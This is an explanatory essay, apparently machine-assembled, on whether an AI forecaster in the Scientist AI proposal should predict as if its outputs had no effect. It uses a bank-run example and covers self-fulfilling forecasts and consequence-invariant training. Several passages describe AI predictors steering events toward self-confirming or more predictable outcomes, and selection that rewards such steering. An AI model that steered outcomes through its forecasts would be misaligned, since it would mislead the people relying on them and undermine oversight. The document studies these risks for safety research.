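# Predicting as if one's own outputs had no effect: counterfactual question or false belief?

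## The dispute and the concepts it needs

Suppose a newspaper asks an AI forecasting system how likely a certain bank is to suffer a run in the coming month, and will print whatever the system answers. A bank lends out most of what its customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once, and a depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. A printed forecast of a probable run creates that expectation. Some depositors withdraw, others see the queue and join it, and a run begins that might not have happened without the forecast. A printed forecast of calm can keep the money in the bank. Either way, the system's answer helps cause the outcome it was asked to predict.

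A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. This problem is much older than AI, and *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, lists some of its names: self-fulfilling prophecy in sociology, reflexivity in economics and performative prediction in machine learning. The prospect of AI systems whose forecasts a great many people would act on is newer, and so is the proposal that such a system should answer as if its own outputs had no effect on the world. This report calls that policy self-exclusion. People disagree about whether it involves an assumption written into the question, like "ignore air resistance" in a physics exercise, or a false belief that the system holds about itself, perhaps even an inability to know something about itself that it should know.

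### Why designers do not want a predictor to pick its answers

If the newspaper prints a high probability that the bank will fail, panic may make that forecast accurate, and if it prints a low one, calm may do the same. Accuracy alone therefore does not settle which forecast the system should give. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) raises the general possibility that a system that only predicts could find several self-confirming answers open to it, and would then in effect be free to choose among them. In the bank's case, whatever determined that choice would decide whether the bank survived. If it were some bias left over from training, that bias would steer events through what looks like honest reporting.

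They also point to a system that maximises the accuracy of its predictions over the long term. Such a system would benefit from making the world more predictable. For example, a bank that has already failed is much easier to forecast than a shaky one. These are old worries about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world because its users act on what it tells them.

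As a remedy, Fornasiere and colleagues propose removing every training signal that would carry information about a prediction's effects, so that training never favours an answer because of what it brings about. They call this consequence invariance. They acknowledge that a difficulty remains, because a system risks systematic error if it ignores the effects of its forecasts, but may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling answers if it takes those effects into account.

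Self-exclusion is one way to break the tie. The system estimates how likely the run would be if its answer had no influence. That probability depends on things like the bank's books and the mood of its depositors, which do not vary with the number the system returns, so the system no longer has to choose between answers. The drawback is that the answer describes a situation other than the one in which people will read it.

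### The Scientist AI of February 2025

The dispute centres on a design called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist best known for his work on deep learning, and twelve co-authors proposed it in February 2025 as an alternative to AI agents that pursue goals on their own. It became the research plan of LawZero, a nonprofit. *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) reported LawZero's launch that June. Bengio and his co-authors trace agency to intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of things a system can do). They want to keep the intelligence, eliminate the goals and narrow the affordances to estimating probabilities. The resulting system would help scientists with research, including research on safer AI, and would check the actions that less trustworthy AI agents propose.

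The design has two components, a world model and an inference machine. The world model takes in observations and generates causal theories that might explain them. Each theory has a weight, which rises with its fit to the data and falls with its length. Every additional bit in a theory's length halves its starting weight, so ten additional bits divide it by 1,024. The inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer. It averages over all the theories by weight instead of using only the best one, though the average is approximate because the exact sum is infeasible to compute. If one theory of the bank's troubles predicts a run and an equally weighted one predicts none, the probability of a run falls between the two predictions. Later texts from LawZero call the inference machine the estimator or the Predictor, and this report uses "Predictor"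 from here on.

The authors write that the system has "no built-in situational awareness", meaning no ready-made knowledge of what it is and where it stands in the world. They also want the Predictor to keep no memory between questions, so that identical questions get the same result, as if from a fresh copy each time. Their reason is that an agent needs some lasting state to carry its goals. A hidden agent that did arise might still piece together its situation from hints in the questions, and one of their safeguards is to leave the AI out of the question's wording.

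The paper proposes self-exclusion as a further precaution in how users phrase questions. Users can ask for predictions about an imagined setting from which the system is absent, or where it is present but "does not affect the rest of the world". The paper's example is an election forecast. More specifically, a user might ask how likely an event is on the assumption that someone deletes the output at once, or that some countermeasure fixed in advance takes effect. Because real readers will see the answer, the paper adds a check in which a second instance of the system estimates whether revealing the first one's answer would cause harm, without altering that answer. In the case of the bank, one instance would estimate the chance of a run supposing that nobody ever saw its forecast, and another would estimate what happens if the newspaper prints it.

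### The two readings

On the question reading, "my outputs have no effect" is a supposition that the Predictor makes for one question and then drops. The Predictor need not believe it, just as a historian can work out what would have followed from a French victory at Waterloo while knowing that France lost. If the same Predictor is asked next whether depositors will react to its forecast, it can return a high probability that they will. Bengio and colleagues (2025) support this reading when they write that such questions need not match the way the world is, provided they are consistent. Fornasiere and colleagues use a related question in training, which asks what the probability of the event would be if the model were to output a particular number. That question supposes a particular output, while self-exclusion supposes an output without influence, but both put the assumption in the question.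 *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the formal version of the proposal, has the Predictor forecast the effects of its own released outputs. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, likewise want a Predictor that can forecast how an action might change the world but is not rewarded in training for causing the change.

On the belief reading, "my outputs have no effect" describes the system itself. In the false-belief version, the world model contains this proposition and gives it a probability close to one, whatever question is asked. In the blind-spot version, nothing in the world model represents the system, so the system cannot deny the proposition. Such a system would forecast a bank run without allowing for the forecast's own effect on depositors. The texts on this side are short and informal. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents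 Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the forum post that announced the 2025 paper, objected to the claim about situational awareness, arguing that a sufficiently powerful system is "pretty likely to hypothesise about itself". The same commenter treated the counterfactual questions as a separate proposal with its own problems. Another forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, lists the aim of "an AI that can't model itself but can still predict the world" among Bengio's philosophically difficult claims, but doesn't argue the point. Both remarks concern the blind spot. Neither critic writes that the system would falsely believe it has no influence, so that version is a reconstruction, based on reading "as if" as a report of the system's own opinion.

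The debate depends on whether each reading is coherent, whether the two lead to different answers, and whether they fail in different ways. All three questions depend on what it means to assume something inside a model of the world, and explaining that requires a few concepts from probability and causal modelling.

### Evidence, causes and interventions

The probability of a statement given some evidence is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the statement is in light of that evidence. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with rain and wet grass, and the numbers used here are invented. Suppose it rains on 30 nights out of 100, and the grass is wet on 27 of the mornings after. The grass is also wet after 14 of the 70 dry nights, because somebody left the sprinkler on. Someone who hasn't looked outside should put the probability of rain at 0.3. Someone who sees wet grass can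 disregard the 59 mornings on which it was dry. Of the remaining 41 mornings, 27 followed rain, so the probability of rain is now 27/41, or about 0.66.

This is conditioning, which means updating probabilities after learning that something is true. Learning that the grass was wet more than doubled the probability of rain, even though wet grass does not cause rain. Conditioning on an event can change the probabilities of its causes as well as its effects, and anyone who uses it to express "my outputs have no effect" has to account for the changes to the causes.

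Conditioning also requires the model to give the evidence a probability above zero. Otherwise the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and any number will satisfy it. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a safety problem because, if a question's assumptions contradict what the system has learned, the system would again be free to choose its answer, which self-exclusion was supposed to prevent.

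A causal model adds the direction of cause and effect. It consists of a diagram, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities once the values of its direct causes are known. For the lawn, arrows run from rain and sprinkler to wet grass, and perhaps from wet grass to a slippery lawn. A table of how often rain and wet grass occur together would be enough for the calculation above, but it wouldn't show what would change if somebody interfered.

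Interference of this kind is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. Suppose a gardener hoses the lawn at dawn every day, whatever the weather. The grass is now wet on all 100 mornings, but rain has still fallen on only 30 of the nights, so the probability of rain stays at 0.3. The usual notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(grass wet), which distinguishes making the grass wet from finding it wet. In the diagram, an intervention deletes the arrows into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it, so the lawn is as slippery after hosing as after rain. An intervention therefore changes the variable's effects and leaves beliefs about its causes unchanged, whereas conditioning can change beliefs about both.

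The difference between conditioning and intervening matters in the bank example. In a causal model of that case, the bank's finances might affect the system's forecast, the forecast might affect what the newspaper prints, and the newspaper might affect whether depositors start a run. The finances would also affect the depositors directly, since they have sources of their own. A Predictor that conditions on the newspaper printing nothing treats the silence as evidence. Perhaps the editor saw an alarming figure and held it back, in which case the bank is probably in trouble and the estimate of a run should go up. A Predictor that treats the silence as an intervention, as though the presses had broken down that night, draws no such inference and removes only the influence of the printed forecast. The safety check in the 2025 proposal would also make silence informative, because it withholds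 the answers that look most likely to do harm.

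## Supposing, believing, acting as if, and leaving out

Imagine that the bank has a 0.2 chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing, and a 0.6 chance if it prints any forecast, because even a mild one makes depositors nervous. The newspaper asks how likely a run is, and the system returns 0.2. The system may have supposed, for this question only, that its outputs have no effect. It may believe that they have none. It may know that depositors will react, but answer as if they won't because its designers gave it an incentive to do so. Or its world model may have no variable for its own outputs, so the prediction leaves out their effect.

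The counterfactual-question reading describes a system that supposes its outputs have no effect. The false-belief reading covers both a system that believes this and one whose model leaves out the relevant variable. Neither reading covers a system that acts as if its outputs had no effect, although the words "as if" suggest that kind of system.

A single answer can't separate these attitudes, because believing something, assuming it and imagining it all involve regarding it as true, as Shah and Velleman (2005) point out in *Doxastic Deliberation*. The attitudes differ in what else the system would do. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* treats belief itself this way, comparing believing that there is beer in the fridge to being hot-tempered, since both consist in fitting a whole pattern of dispositions.

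Four tests show the pattern. To test scope, we can ask the system another question, such as how many cashiers the bank will need on the day the forecast appears, and see whether the assumption affects that answer too. To test whether the system can drop the assumption, we can ask for the chance of a run as things actually stand. To test its response to contrary evidence, we can show it records of other banks where depositors queued within hours of a printed forecast. To test what the answer asserts, we can ask whether 0.2 was a mistake if the forecast turns out to affect the chance of a run.

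### Supposing

Most philosophical accounts of supposing go back to a footnote by Frank Ramsey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* reprints. Ramsey wrote that when two people argue over "If p, then q?" and neither knows whether p is true, they provisionally add p to what they already know and debate q from there. This became the Ramsey test, in which you judge a conditional by adding its "if" part to your beliefs, adjusting the rest as little as possible, and seeing how likely the "then" part has become. *The Method of Thought Experiments* (2024) describes the procedure as belief revision in offline mode. Michael Shaffer reports a similar phrase from the philosopher David Lewis, "feigned minimal belief revision". Because the revision is feigned, the real beliefs remain afterwards, so a system that supposes can pass the dropping test.

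Ramsey's footnote adds that for anyone already certain that p is false, the question "ceases to mean anything", unless it asks what some law or hypothesis implies. A Predictor that has seen depositors react to printed forecasts is at least nearly certain that its outputs have effects. It can still use how banks and depositors behave to work out what would follow if its outputs had no effect, but this differs from treating "no effect" as news that might be true.

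A pair of sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* credits to Ernest Adams, shows how far apart the two exercises are:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that Kennedy died of gunshot wounds should accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is much more doubtful, since it seems to require a second gunman waiting in reserve. *The Method of Thought Experiments* attributes the difference to what we hold fixed. With "didn't", we keep our knowledge that somebody killed Kennedy and look for another killer. With "hadn't", we set that knowledge aside too. Philosophers call the first indicative supposition and the second counterfactual supposition.

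The same contrast applies to the bank example. Suppose a run followed last month's forecast. "If the forecast didn't cause the run, something else did" is hard to deny. "If the forecast had had no influence, something else would have caused a run" is a much bolder claim. A Predictor that supposes "no effect" in the indicative manner keeps the run as a known fact and needs another explanation for it, perhaps some hidden weakness in the bank. It then raises its estimate for next month, because it has attributed the forecast's effect to the bank's condition. Self-exclusion therefore needs the counterfactual manner.

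Lewis supplied the arithmetic for the counterfactual manner in 1976 and called it imaging. His example, which *The Method of Thought Experiments* retells, has three equally likely possible worlds, and it carries over easily to the bank:

- The bank is sound and the newspaper prints the forecast.
- The bank is sound and the newspaper prints nothing.
- The bank is weak and the newspaper prints nothing, because the editor held back an alarming figure.

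The bank is weak in one of three equally likely worlds. Suppose that the newspaper prints nothing. Conditioning removes the world with the printed forecast and scales up the other two until they sum to 1. Each gets 1/2, so the probability of a weak bank rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Imaging instead moves the removed world's probability to the remaining world most like it, where the bank is just as sound and only the printing is missing. The probability of a sound bank is then 2/3, and the probability of a weak bank stays at 1/3.

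In this example imaging gives the same result as do(nothing printed), because "most like it" meant "with the same finances". A different measure of similarity would give a different number. Wolfgang Schwarz notes a more general version, due to Peter Gärdenfors, which can divide the probability of an excluded world among several others. Gärdenfors also proved that conditioning preserves every certainty, whereas imaging may not. This explains the Oswald pair. We are certain that Kennedy was killed, so we still believe it when we suppose that Oswald didn't kill him, but we may not when we suppose that Oswald hadn't.

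Supposing something also differs from learning it, even when the supposition is indicative. Lewis (1986), in a postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, gives the example "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it." This is sensible, because a KGB that could install a president could presumably control the news as well. But if Lewis had learned that Reagan worked for the KGB, he would have believed it, and the prediction would have failed. When we learn something, it also becomes true that we have learned it, and we need not suppose that when we only suppose the thing itself. A Predictor can likewise suppose that its outputs have no effect without supposing that it believes this. It also doesn't have to suppose whatever would have persuaded it, such as news that the paper had gone out of business, which might be evidence about the local economy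 and so about the bank.

A system can coherently suppose, while producing an output, that the output has no effect. We can reason about a supposition even when the act of considering it proves it false. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example "If thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished." Anyone who considers this sentence is thinking, and so knows that the "if" part is false, but can still see that the whole sentence is false too. Impossible assumptions do cause trouble. On the orthodox view, which Williamson defends, every counterfactual with an impossible assumption is true, so "there would be a run" and "there would be no run" would both follow. "My outputs have no effect" avoids this problem as long as it describes something possible, such as a night when the presses break down.

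### Believing

A system that believes "my outputs have no effect" relies on that belief in every question it answers. It will forecast an ordinary day for the cashiers. When the newspaper asks for the chance of a run as things stand, it answers 0.2 again, because it believes its forecast can't change that chance.

The question in the dropping test has to be about the actual bank, with no "if". Believers can suppose the opposite of what they believe, so a question that begins "If depositors do react to your forecast" might well get 0.6 from this system. That would only show that it can reason about a hypothesis it rejects. The test also requires that the designers sometimes let the system drop the supposition, because a supposition it can never drop is hard to tell from a belief.

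Contrary evidence weakens a belief unless the belief is held with certainty. Suppose a system gives "no effect" a probability of 0.99 and then learns that the newspaper printed forecasts about five similar banks, all of which suffered runs. Each run has a probability of 0.2 if forecasts have no effect and 0.6 if they have the effect described above, so each run divides the odds in favour of "no effect" by three. After five runs, the odds have fallen from 99:1 to 99:243, which is a probability of about 0.29. If the system had started with a probability of exactly 1, no number of runs would have changed it, and the system would have had to attribute every run to something other than the forecasts.

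If a system only supposes that its outputs have no effect, the same records change its ordinary estimate but not the supposition. Similarly, the presence of air is no objection to solving a physics problem without air resistance.

### Acting as if

People often rely on claims they don't believe. A defence lawyer, for example, can build her case on a client's story that she doubts. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An essay on belief and acceptance* (1992) is mainly about this difference between believing a claim and accepting it. For Cohen, a belief is a disposition to feel that something is true when the subject comes up. It comes in degrees, and we don't choose it. Acceptance is a voluntary policy of taking something as given. It is all or nothing, and it extends to whatever we can deduce from what we accept.

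Paglieri doubts that acceptance needs a category of its own. In *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, he argues that two well-known versions of it, Bas van Fraassen's and Michael Bratman's, reduce to combinations of simpler components and are useful only as shorthand. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe one such combination for artificial agents in full mathematical detail. They combine true beliefs with an altered reward, so that the agent acts as if something false were true.

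Armstrong and O'Rourke's agents are reinforcement learners, which choose actions to get the highest expected score, or reward. An indifference method changes the reward so that the agent has no reason to care about some event. One goal is what they call effective disbelief, where the agent behaves as if the event could never happen. Throughout, they assume that the agent has the true model of its world and uses it.

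Their example is a coin, to which we can add a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 100 on heads. If the coin is fair, the bet loses 49.5 on average, so a sensible agent declines it. An agent convinced that the coin always lands tails accepts it. Now suppose an agent knows the coin is fair, but its designers have fixed its reward at 0 whenever the coin lands heads. Accepting the bet then brings it an average reward of 0.5, while declining brings 0. This agent also accepts, and would do so however large the loss on heads, even though it would still report that heads has a probability of 0.5.

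The general result takes one line. Call the event Z, and fix the reward at a constant c whenever Z happens. Then

expected reward = P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × (expected ordinary reward if Z does not happen).

If the agent can't influence Z, then P(Z), P(not Z) and c are the same whatever it does. Its choices affect only the expression in brackets, which is what an agent that ruled out Z would try to maximise, so both agents rank their options in the same order.

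The method also works in the paper's less artificial running example. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to people wearing them, earning a point per sale. A human checks the ID of one visitor in a hundred, corrects any mistake, and docks the robot a point for it. Half the visitors are under age, and looks indicate age correctly two times out of three. The robot's best strategy is to give everybody a wristband, which earns 0.99 points per visitor, while going by looks would earn about 0.50. Armstrong and O'Rourke then count the reward only for visitors the human checks. Among those, giving a wristband to someone who looks adult earns 1/3 of a point on average, giving one to someone who looks under age loses 1/3, and refusing either one earns 0. The robot now behaves as if a human checked everyone, while still knowing that a human checks one in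 a hundred.

All this depends on the agent having no influence over Z. If the agent whose reward is 0 on heads could influence the coin, it would have a reason to make tails more likely. For a forecaster, Z might be "the newspaper prints my answer". If an editor reads the answer before deciding whether to print it, the forecaster has some influence over Z, and the equivalence fails. One way to restore it is to erase some answers at random, regardless of their content.

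Applying the idea to a forecaster raises a further difficulty, because a forecast asserts something, whereas a bet on tails doesn't assert that the coin will land tails. If the system's own model gives the run a probability of 0.6 and incentives make it print 0.2, it is misreporting its estimate, unless readers know what the number means. The 2026 version of Scientist AI avoids this problem. Bengio and colleagues call their Predictor "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They want to achieve this through consequence-invariant training, which doesn't reward outcomes and so leaves designers no such reward to neutralise. Such a Predictor can report 0.6 even when the newspaper is going to print the forecast, and their definition of honesty requires it to report its best estimate regardless of the answer's effects.

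### Leaving out

In the last case, the system has no attitude toward the effects of its outputs. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a forum post that its author labels preliminary brainstorming, proposes a system whose world model contains no concept of "me". In the discussion underneath, the author explains that to learn how it affects the world, a system must know both what it is doing (for example, that it has just written a 0 into some register) and what follows from that (for example, that programmers read the register and change their behaviour). The proposal removes the first kind of knowledge, so the model would miss causal connections between itself and the world "even if such connections are blatant".

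One commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* accepted that such a system would probably be safe from the problems of agency, but objected that nobody knows how to build one. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training for accuracy could well produce the concept the system is supposed to lack. The commenter and the post's author also argued about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. The method isn't computable, so it can't be one of its own hypotheses, which seems to make it a clean example of a system that leaves itself out. Both became less sure of this, since the method might still form an approximate model of itself. A later post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, replaced the proposal. In a note at the top of the later post, the author writes that they are no longer excited about that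 direction either.

If the model has no variable for printed forecasts, the system fails the dropping test in a way that a believer doesn't. It answers 0.2 even when the question begins "If depositors do react to your forecast", because the model has nothing for those words to refer to. The records of the five banks don't count against any belief about forecasts. The system can only treat those runs as chance or as signs that banks are weaker than it had estimated.

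How much the model leaves out matters, though. Suppose it covers newspapers and the forecasts they print, and lacks only the connection between the number the system is now computing and the figure in tomorrow's paper. The system may still predict that the paper will print some forecast and that depositors will react to it, so its answer could come close to 0.6. A system can therefore fail to exclude its own influence even when it does not represent the printed forecast as its own.

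The table shows how each attitude does on the four tests when the newspaper is certain to print the answer. In the last row, the model does not include printed forecasts.

| Attitude to "my outputs have no effect" | Scope | Dropping | Contrary evidence | What the answer "0.2" asserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing | Only questions that state the assumption | Returns 0.6 for the bank as things stand | Changes the ordinary estimate and leaves the supposition alone | A run has a chance of 0.2 if the outputs have no effect |
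| Believing | Every question | Returns 0.2 as things stand, and 0.6 only when asked to suppose the opposite | Weakens the belief, unless its probability is exactly 1 | A run has a chance of 0.2 |
| Acting as if | Every choice that the altered incentives cover | The model holds 0.6 throughout, but the answer changes only if the incentives do | Changes the beliefs and leaves the behaviour alone | A run has a chance of 0.2, contrary to the system's own estimate, unless readers know the convention |
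| Missing variable | Every question | Returns 0.2 however the question is put | Looks like chance, or like the work of other causes | A run has a chance of 0.2, with no claim about the outputs either way |

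## The assumption as part of the question

LawZero's designers want the Predictor to suppose something about its own output, and they changed that supposition between 2025 and 2026. In the original proposal of February 2025, a user can write into the question that the system's output has no influence on the world. In the formal version of July 2026, the question can specify what the system releases, including that it releases nothing. The later Predictor is therefore meant to forecast the effects of its own answers, and it uses the no-effect assumption only as a baseline.

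### A sandbox made of words

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and his co-authors compare the no-effect assumption to a sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software. The assumption only changes the situation the question describes, whereas a real sandbox limits what a program can reach. They hoped the assumption would prevent self-fulfilling prophecies and keep the system from tampering with its reward or its own code.

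The same device applies when scientists ask the system to design an experiment. A good experiment reduces uncertainty about which theory is right, but so does a rigged instrument that always gives the same reading. To rule out rigging, the question can be about an imagined world that doesn't contain the AI's computations. This is a stronger assumption than somebody deleting the output, because it also removes the computer.

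The assumption protects only the questions that state it. If the newspaper leaves it out, the question is about the real world, where readers will see the forecast. As a second safeguard, the 2025 proposal used a fixed dataset for training, with no contact with the outside world. Later texts put more weight on this safeguard.

In his October 2025 slides, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, Bengio (2025) described the aim in terms of the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. The loss can fall because the prediction becomes more accurate or because the prediction influences events in the outside world so that they match it. Bengio wanted each training update to be "oblivious" to this influence, so that a system would gain no advantage from steering events.

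Fornasiere and colleagues' training questions suppose a particular output, q. Asking these questions with several values of q shows how the chance of a bank run depends on the forecast, so none of them assumes that the forecast has no effect. Fornasiere and colleagues add that getting accurate answers remains an open problem.

### The release variable

In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues specify more exactly where the supposition belongs. They distinguish the trained Predictor, Q, from the release variable, written as Q with a tilde over it. Q is a function that takes a question and returns a probability. The release variable is what the system actually puts out in response to that question. The Scaffold, which is ordinary code, takes Q's output and decides what to release. If Q returns 0.42, the Scaffold may release 0.42, some other number, or the symbol "noprediction", which means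 that no answer goes out. Q itself never returns that symbol.

The Predictor's model of the world includes the release variable, alongside variables for things like rain and bank runs. This makes the model harder to define, because every question needs a release variable, and somebody could also ask whether "the published chance of a run is above 0.5" is true. That question needs its own release variable, and so on without end. Bengio and colleagues avoid a circular definition by building the language in levels. They start with ordinary statements, add statements about the answers released to questions about those, and repeat.

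They also divide the variables by time. The past contains the training data and everything that might have caused it. Release variables belong to the future, and no causal model in the system may let a release influence the data from which the Predictor learned. Setting a release by intervention can then change the Predictor's probabilities only for future events. If the bank's bad loans have already left traces in the training data, supposing that the newspaper prints a warning gives the Predictor no new evidence about those loans, but it can still raise the Predictor's probability that depositors will queue tomorrow.

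The 2026 design's central requirement is that the Predictor correctly answer questions containing do(release = q), while no training signal runs from the release back into Q. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, describes the effects of a prediction as simply more causal chains for the system to model. This is hard to reconcile with either version of the belief reading, at least as an account of what the design is meant to do, because the system has a variable for its published answers and its designers require it to work out the effects of those answers.

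It is less clear whether a real system could meet the requirement. A new Predictor has never published anything, so it has no record of how people respond to its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues assume that every future variable works by the same causal mechanism as some past one. In the bank's case, the Predictor might learn from how depositors reacted when a rating agency downgraded other banks. Bengio and colleagues also suggest adding small, staged situations to the training data in which a forecast changes the outcome. But if the public comes to trust the Predictor far more than it trusted the rating agency, a Predictor that learned from downgrades will underestimate the effect of its forecasts.

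The mathematics is also unfinished, because expressions containing do(...) are not yet part of the paper's formal language. The paper sketches how to add them but leaves the details for later. The requirement therefore describes how the Predictor should behave without a full formal account of the questions it should answer.

### The bank in numbers

A constructed example shows what the release variable does to the newspaper's question. Suppose that the bank is weak with probability 0.2 and sound with probability 0.8. The newspaper either publishes a warning based on the system's answer or publishes nothing. The chance of a run depends on both the bank and the newspaper:

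| State of the bank | Chance of a run if the newspaper publishes a warning | Chance of a run if it publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (probability 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sound (probability 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A warning is dangerous even for a sound bank, which is six times as likely to suffer a run with one as without. To find the overall chance of a run when the newspaper publishes nothing, the Predictor weights the right-hand column by how likely each state of the bank is:

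P(run | do(nothing published)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

This is the no-release baseline. The middle column gives the chance of a run with a warning:

P(run | do(warning published)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66.

The newspaper could also ask the plain question, "How likely is a run?", without supposing anything about what it will print. The answer then depends on how likely a warning is. Say the editor decides by tossing a coin, so that a warning has a probability of 0.5 whatever the state of the bank. The plain answer is

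P(run) = 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.42.

The plain question therefore includes the effect of the warning, weighted by the chance that a warning appears, which is why the answer is more than twice the no-release baseline. Anyone who wants the figure that leaves out this effect, 0.18, has to ask for it explicitly.

The Predictor uses the same model of the bank to produce all three numbers, so its beliefs about depositors are the same when it returns 0.18 for one question and 0.42 for the next.

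The coin toss also makes the example simpler than most real cases, because the warning carries no information about the bank. Learning that no warning appeared therefore leads to the same 0.18 as preventing one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), an outside commentary on LawZero's programme, makes the general point that conditioning and intervening differ only if the predictor models the process that generates its own report. They coincide when somebody gives it hypothetical reports. In the bank example, they would differ if an editor studied the bank's accounts before deciding what to print.

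### Forecasts that survive their own publication

Since the Predictor can estimate what a release would do, the Scaffold has to decide which number to release. Bengio and colleagues propose a consistency condition. A published number q should satisfy

q = Q(run | do(release = q)),

which means that the Predictor would still give q as its estimate after taking the publication of q into account.

In the bank example, the newspaper now receives the system's number and prints a warning only if it is 0.5 or higher. The plain answer of 0.42, calculated when a coin decided whether the warning was printed, now fails the condition, because releasing it produces no warning and the chance of a run is then 0.18. Releasing 0.18 meets the condition, because no warning appears and the chance is 0.18. Releasing 0.66 also meets it, because it triggers the warning, which makes the chance 0.66.

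So two very different forecasts would both prove well calibrated, and the 2025 proposal raised the Predictor's freedom to choose between them as a concern. The 2026 design gives that choice to the Scaffold, which uses criteria that people have written in advance and can audit, such as a preference for the answer with the lower predicted harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* also places the problem of multiple answers in the Scaffold. The Predictor has no choice to make, because each question about a specified release has a single right answer.

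In other cases, no published number matches the risk that results from publishing it. Suppose the central bank rescues any bank whose published risk is 0.5 or higher, which cuts the chance of a run to 0.05, but does nothing below that level, where the chance is 0.6. Publishing 0.6 is then far too high because it triggers a rescue, and publishing 0.05 is far too low because it doesn't. Bengio and colleagues would have the Scaffold look for the number with the smallest gap between forecast and result. To two decimal places, that number is 0.49, which leads to a chance of 0.6. The Scaffold would therefore publish a figure 0.11 below the Predictor's own estimate of the resulting risk. That may be the best available compromise, but readers would need to know that the published figure is no longer the Predictor's estimate of anything.

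The paper's definitions also leave some doubt about which number is released. When the authors measure the risk of releasing an answer, they take the answer to be an exact or approximate solution of the consistency condition. But when they define the guarded system covered by their safety theorem, they use Q's answer to the question as the user asked it, which would be 0.42 for a newspaper that tosses a coin.

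Neither definition requires the system to publish the no-release baseline. In the threshold example, 0.18 passes the consistency condition only because a low forecast has the same effect as silence. If publishing 0.18 reassured depositors and cut the chance of a run to 0.1, the forecast would fail the condition, although the baseline would still be 0.18. In the safety analysis, the Scaffold uses the baseline to check how much more likely a harm becomes if an answer is released than if none is.

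### Why the training needs no pretence

The 2025 sandbox was meant to remove the system's reason to influence events. In the 2026 paper, consequence-invariant training is meant to do this instead, and the bank example shows what could go wrong without it.

Suppose developers judge a forecaster after deployment by its average squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. Both of the self-consistent forecasts match the true chances, but they don't score equally well. Publishing 0.66 gives an average squared error of 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.22, while publishing 0.18 gives 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.15. Developers who select for lower error will therefore keep the version that publishes 0.18 and keeps depositors calm.

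That suits the depositors only by luck. If a warning instead caused a run with probability 0.98, a published forecast of 0.98 would have an average squared error of about 0.02, and the developers would keep the version that ruins the bank. The score favors forecasts that make outcomes predictable, whether or not those outcomes are good. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who is asked to predict how the team will do. The player could try to make the prediction correct by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly on purpose.

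Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of selection. In their design, nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. The rule also forbids choosing among saved versions of the system on this basis. A team that deployed three versions and kept the one with the best forecasting record would break the rule, even without an explicit reward.

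Training compares the Predictor's answers with a fixed target, the probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and the training data. The loss is zero only when the answers match that target. If people later observe effects of the system's forecasts, developers can add those observations to the data for a later training run, where they count as evidence like any other. Doing so doesn't retroactively credit the current Predictor for causing those effects.

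This procedure never needs the Predictor to assume that its outputs have no effect. Suppose the training data contain twenty reports of banks that had runs soon after a newspaper published a warning, and reports of similar banks that had no warning and no run. A Predictor that assumes such warnings have no effect will explain these reports badly and get a worse loss. Training therefore pushes it towards recognising that forecasts influence depositors, including its own forecasts when they reach depositors in the same way. Training does not reward it for using that influence, because the reports in the dataset stay the same whatever it later publishes.

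People train the system without rewarding it for steering events, and this requires no false statement about the system's place in the world. The 2025 assumption was meant to remove the motive to steer by changing the question, but once training removes that motive, the question can describe the world as it is.

### The formal test

Banning explicit rewards may not be enough, since a training method could favour certain outcomes without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a mathematical condition based on symmetry. It covers every rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when any such rearrangement is applied to the question. For example, if a fair coin will be tossed tomorrow, one rearrangement swaps heads and tails. A Predictor that gives each side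 a probability of 0.5 passes, but one that gives heads 0.6 fails, because the swap turns a question about heads into one about tails, to which it answers 0.4.

The target of training passes this test, and the proof is short. Write x for what the question assumes, y for what it asks about, and D for the training data. The target probability is

P(y | x, D) = P(y and x and D) / P(x and D).

A rearrangement does not change D, because D is in the past. It may turn x and y into other events, but by definition it preserves the prior probability of every combination. The numerator and denominator therefore stay the same, and so does the answer.

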